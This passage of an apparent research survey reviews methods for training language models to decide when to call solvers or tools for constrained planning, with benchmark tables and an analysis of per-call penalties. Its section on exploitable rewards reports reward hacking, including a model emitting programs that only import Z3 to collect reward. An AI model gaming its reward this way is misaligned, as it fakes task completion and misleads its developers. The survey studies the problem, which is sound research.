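| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 14.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with ReTool | 83.5 | 47.9 |
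| Qwen3.5-9B with SAT-RL | 97.2 | 59.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0 | 72.5 |

Comparing SAT-RL with the untrained model overstates the gains, because fewer than a fifth of the untrained model's answers on SAT-Bench were in a readable format. ReTool is a better baseline, and SAT-RL beat it by 12 points on the unfamiliar puzzles. Of these, the closest to planning are those that require a sequence of moves, such as sliding-tile puzzles, on which SAT-RL scored 46.0% and ReTool 22.9%.

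It is less clear how far the habit of calling a solver carried over. The training prompts required a particular solver, while the evaluation prompts didn't mention solvers. Sun and Meel don't report how often the model called one on Enigmata. The higher scores suggest it did so fairly often, and in one worked example it chose a solver, without being told to, to place stars on a grid.

In that example, the first program reported that the puzzle had no solution. The model reasoned that a well-formed puzzle must have one, found its mistake and solved the puzzle. That reasoning works for puzzles that are guaranteed to have a solution, but a traveller's request may not have one. A model that assumes a solution exists might keep rewriting a correct program until it stopped reporting that the 350-dollar trip is impossible.

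SAT-RL also gave the model no practice in deciding whether to call a solver, because every training puzzle required one.

Two other studies train models to use solvers for planning itself. *NSDL* (2026) trains a model to describe multi-robot tasks to a fixed solver. The reward scores the plan the model writes out at the end, so the model also learns to copy the solver's plan correctly. The study trains a separate model for each of its two benchmarks.

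*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trains a model to write PDDL without human-written examples. It warns that a solver's feedback alone isn't a faithful training signal. Rewarding the model whenever the solver returns a plan would also reward mistranslations, such as encoding one hotel night when the request was for two.

### Deciding whether to call

Three studies from 2025 each train a different part of the system to decide whether to delegate: a probe, the model that does the work, or a second model that directs it.

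*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MeCo, a method that leaves the language model unchanged. The model answers "yes" or "no" to whether it needs a tool. A probe then scores the model's hidden state at that word, and the system uses the score to decide whether to accept the answer. To build the probe, Li and colleagues recorded hidden states under pairs of contrasting instructions and found the main direction in which the states differed. They used sample questions to set separate score thresholds for "yes" and "no" answers.

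On the Metatool benchmark, this raised Llama-3-8B's share of correct decisions from 58.3% to 74.0%. The same thresholds also worked on a second benchmark, where accuracy on multi-turn conversations rose from 50% to 69%.

Supervised training of the model did better on Metatool, reaching 80.8% without the probe. But on an unfamiliar task, judging whether a particular tool was useful for a question, the trained model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 61.0%. It seems to have learned to recognize the kinds of questions that need tools in Metatool, which didn't help when the tool offered was the wrong one. The study scored only the decisions, so it doesn't show whether better decisions led to better answers.

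*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) trains models to decide at each step of a problem whether to use a tool. The tools were code, web search and asking the user. To create the training examples, GPT-4o split questions into steps, labelled each step as needing a tool or not, and wrote a reason for the label. Training Llama and Mistral models on these examples cut tool calls by 24% on average.

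The reduction in tool calls also held on two unfamiliar sets of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, calls per question fell from 2.53 to 0.76 on school mathematics, with accuracy unchanged at about 83%. On questions about new and obscure facts, calls fell from 4.03 to 1.06, and accuracy rose from 16.5% to 29.9%. But the model still called a tool unnecessarily on 38% of the school problems.

Training sometimes increased the number of calls. When requests left out details, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model asked the user 3.3 questions per request after training, up from 1.8, and recovered far more of the missing details. This may be the study's most useful result for travel, since neither a solver nor a verifier can determine whether "around 400 dollars" allows 410.

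Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSteer*, trained a small model to direct a larger one. Llama-3.1-8B instructs GPT-4o to answer in text or write code, reviews the result, and can give new instructions for up to five rounds. It uses a script that checks whether the code contains any real search or calculation, to catch programs with hardcoded answers, and code that GPT-4o writes to test its own answer.

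The small model first imitated successful conversations, then learned from pairs of instructions in which one had led to a better result than the other. The scores below are averages for 28 kinds of puzzle seen in training and nine unfamiliar ones. The score on each puzzle is a percentage of the best result any tested method achieved on it.

| System | Familiar puzzles | Unfamiliar puzzles |
|---|---|---|
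| GPT-4o alone | 59.3 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o, one trained choice between text and code | 79.7 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o with CodeSteer | 88.1 | 81.3 |
| o1 alone | 83.8 | 79.4 |

A single trained choice therefore gave most of the gain, and the later rounds added the rest. Performance on planning was weaker than the averages suggest. CodeSteer raised GPT-4o's success rate from 0% to 100% on Sudoku but only from 43% to 52% on Blocksworld, where o1 scored 100%. The study didn't offer GPT-4o a classical planner, so the model had to write its own search for Blocksworld.

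### Putting a price on each call

A developer who uses reinforcement learning can discourage unnecessary solver calls by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each one. Suppose a correct plan earns 1 point, a wrong plan earns 0, and each solver call subtracts 0.1. If the model is right 95% of the time with the solver, calling it once earns 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 on average. Planning directly earns *p*₀, the model's own chance of being right, so it earns more only if *p*₀ is above 0.85.

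With a larger penalty, the model stops making calls that it needs:

| Penalty per call | Direct plans win when the model is right more than |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94% of the time |
| 0.1 | 85% of the time |
| 0.5 | 45% of the time |
| 0.95 | 0% of the time |

With a penalty of 0.5 for calling the solver, a model that plans correctly half the time learns to plan without it, and users get ten times as many wrong plans as they would with it. With a penalty of 0.95, the model gains nothing by calling the solver, even for requests it rarely gets right.

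By the same delegation rule, the right penalty is *c*/*L*, the cost of a call divided by the loss from a wrong plan. If a call costs 5 cents and a wrong plan costs 50 cents, the penalty should be 0.1. If a wrong plan would instead waste 300 dollars of nonrefundable tickets, the penalty should be less than 0.0002.

A penalty that small can be far too weak on one request and surprisingly strong on another, as Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) show in *Act Wisely*. A common training method compares several attempts at the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their spread. When some attempts are right and others wrong, correctness accounts for nearly all the spread, and the penalty has almost no influence. But if every attempt is right, the penalty is the only source of differences in reward, and the division magnifies it to full strength.

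A single combined score can also rate very different results the same. With a penalty of 0.1 per call, a correct plan that took ten calls scores 0, the same as a wrong plan that took none. Planning agents often need many more than ten calls. GPT-5.2 made about 224 per trip on DeepPlanning, so even a penalty of 0.005 per call would make a correct plan score lower than a wrong one made without any calls.

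Yan and colleagues avoid this by scoring correctness and economy separately. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training compares all of them for correctness. It then compares only the correct attempts for economy, giving an attempt with *T* calls a score of 1/(*T* + 1). The final update combines the two comparisons, with a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.15 for economy.

If three correct attempts to plan a trip make 0, 1 and 3 solver calls, their economy scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so training favours the one without calls. Wrong attempts get no credit for making few calls. If every correct attempt calls the solver once, they all have the same economy score and training doesn't discourage the call.

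This method still penalises calls, though less obviously. If half the attempts use one call and 95% of those are correct, these weights favour answering directly once more than about 87% of direct answers are correct. That threshold is reasonable when mistakes are minor but too low when they are serious.

Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on questions about images, web searches and mathematics. They report that tool use fell from 98% to 2% and accuracy rose. On one test of fine visual detail, accuracy rose from 88.7% without the economy score to 91.1% with the score weighted at 0.15, but fell to 87.4% at a weight of 0.20. None of the tasks involved planning. A model may be able to read a chart correctly without zooming in, but planning can require facts that it has to look up, such as tomorrow's train times.

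### Predicting its own accuracy

If a model can predict its own accuracy, ordinary software can use that prediction to determine whether to delegate, with a different threshold for each request. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (September 2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. Without training, the models' numerical confidence estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out of the training data.

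But the models' predictions followed accuracy only on questions close to the training data. On more distant questions, they followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer, right or wrong. For one model on unfamiliar medical topics, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When that model reliably chose the same wrong answer, it often predicted that it would be right.

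Consistency is still useful, because a model that gives different answers to the same question is probably unsure. But it misses confident mistakes, probably including those OpenAI's models made when they misread travel days in Natural Plan. A verifier that counts the days correctly would catch those errors.

Consistency is also harder to interpret in planning than on multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer. A weekend trip may have dozens of valid plans, so a model that writes a different one each time isn't necessarily unsure. Yax and colleagues didn't let the models reason before answering, so their results may not apply to models that reason for several minutes about an itinerary.

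### Labels that go out of date

Training a model to decide when it needs help requires examples labelled "needs help" or "doesn't", and the correct labels depend on the model. In the Blocksworld experiment by Salas, the model failed 79 of 80 problems without reasoning, so a developer could have labelled those 79 as needing help. After training on 24 plans, the model failed only 23. More than half of the labels would then have been wrong, and a model trained on them would have kept asking for help it no longer needed.

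Yan and colleagues found this problem in existing collections of tool-use examples, many of them built with weaker models. They removed the examples that their starting model solved without tools in all eight attempts. SMART has a related weakness, because GPT-4o labelled the steps for models of very different sizes.

Reinforcement learning partly avoids stale labels, since it scores what the current model does. But the model stops learning when to call a solver once that training ends. If its developer later gives it a better solver or trains it to plan better, it keeps its old habits until someone trains the decision again.

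### Rewards that models can exploit

A model learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the developer wanted. When Sun and Meel removed the point for an equivalent formula, the model began to write programs that imported Z3, printed a message confirming the import, and did nothing else. These programs still earned the 0.1 reward for running code with the right solver. The formula was correct in 80.6% of solver calls, compared with 94.0% under the full reward.

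The equivalence test also misses some errors. In one training example with four conditions, the model's program left one out and still earned the full reward, because the other three happened to imply it. Omitting the museum's 14:00 start is similarly harmless when both flights land in the morning, but it could produce a wrong plan for a traveller who lands in the afternoon. Any two formulas without a solution are equivalent, so on an impossible puzzle the model would earn the point for any contradiction, even one unrelated to the conditions.

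Chen and colleagues anticipated another shortcut, in which the small model learns to give up early. Their scores favour short conversations, so a wrong answer in round two gets −2 and one in round five gets −5. Training on that comparison would teach the model to prefer the earlier failure, so they used a pair of instructions for training only if at least one had a positive score.

The VAL reward has a similar flaw. A plan with one illegal step scores −0.1, while a plan that VAL can't parse scores 0. A model that can't yet write a legal plan would therefore score higher by producing output that VAL can't parse. The initial round of imitation probably prevented this, since the model could already solve about half of the problems.

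### Training the whole decision

No study appears to have trained a model to make the whole decision about delegating planning requests with hard constraints. SAT-RL and *NSDL* train models to use a solver they are required to call. CodeSteer trains a choice between answering in text and writing a program, and it includes some planning puzzles, but a separate model makes the choice, and the program is limited to what GPT-4o can write. *Act Wisely* trains the model itself to choose, but on images and mathematics.

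Most of what such a study would need already exists, including TREK's travel requests and scoring code. A model could attempt each request alone, with a solver, and after asking the traveller a question. The reward could subtract a penalty for each kind of help, based on the actual burden it imposes.

The test would have to include kinds of constraint that were absent from training, or it couldn't reveal failures like those of Belcamino's model in new domains or the fine-tuned Llama with unfamiliar tools. It would also need requests that the model plans better alone, because it makes mistakes translating them into the solver's formal language. Otherwise a model could score almost perfectly by calling the solver every time, and nobody could tell whether it had learned when to delegate.
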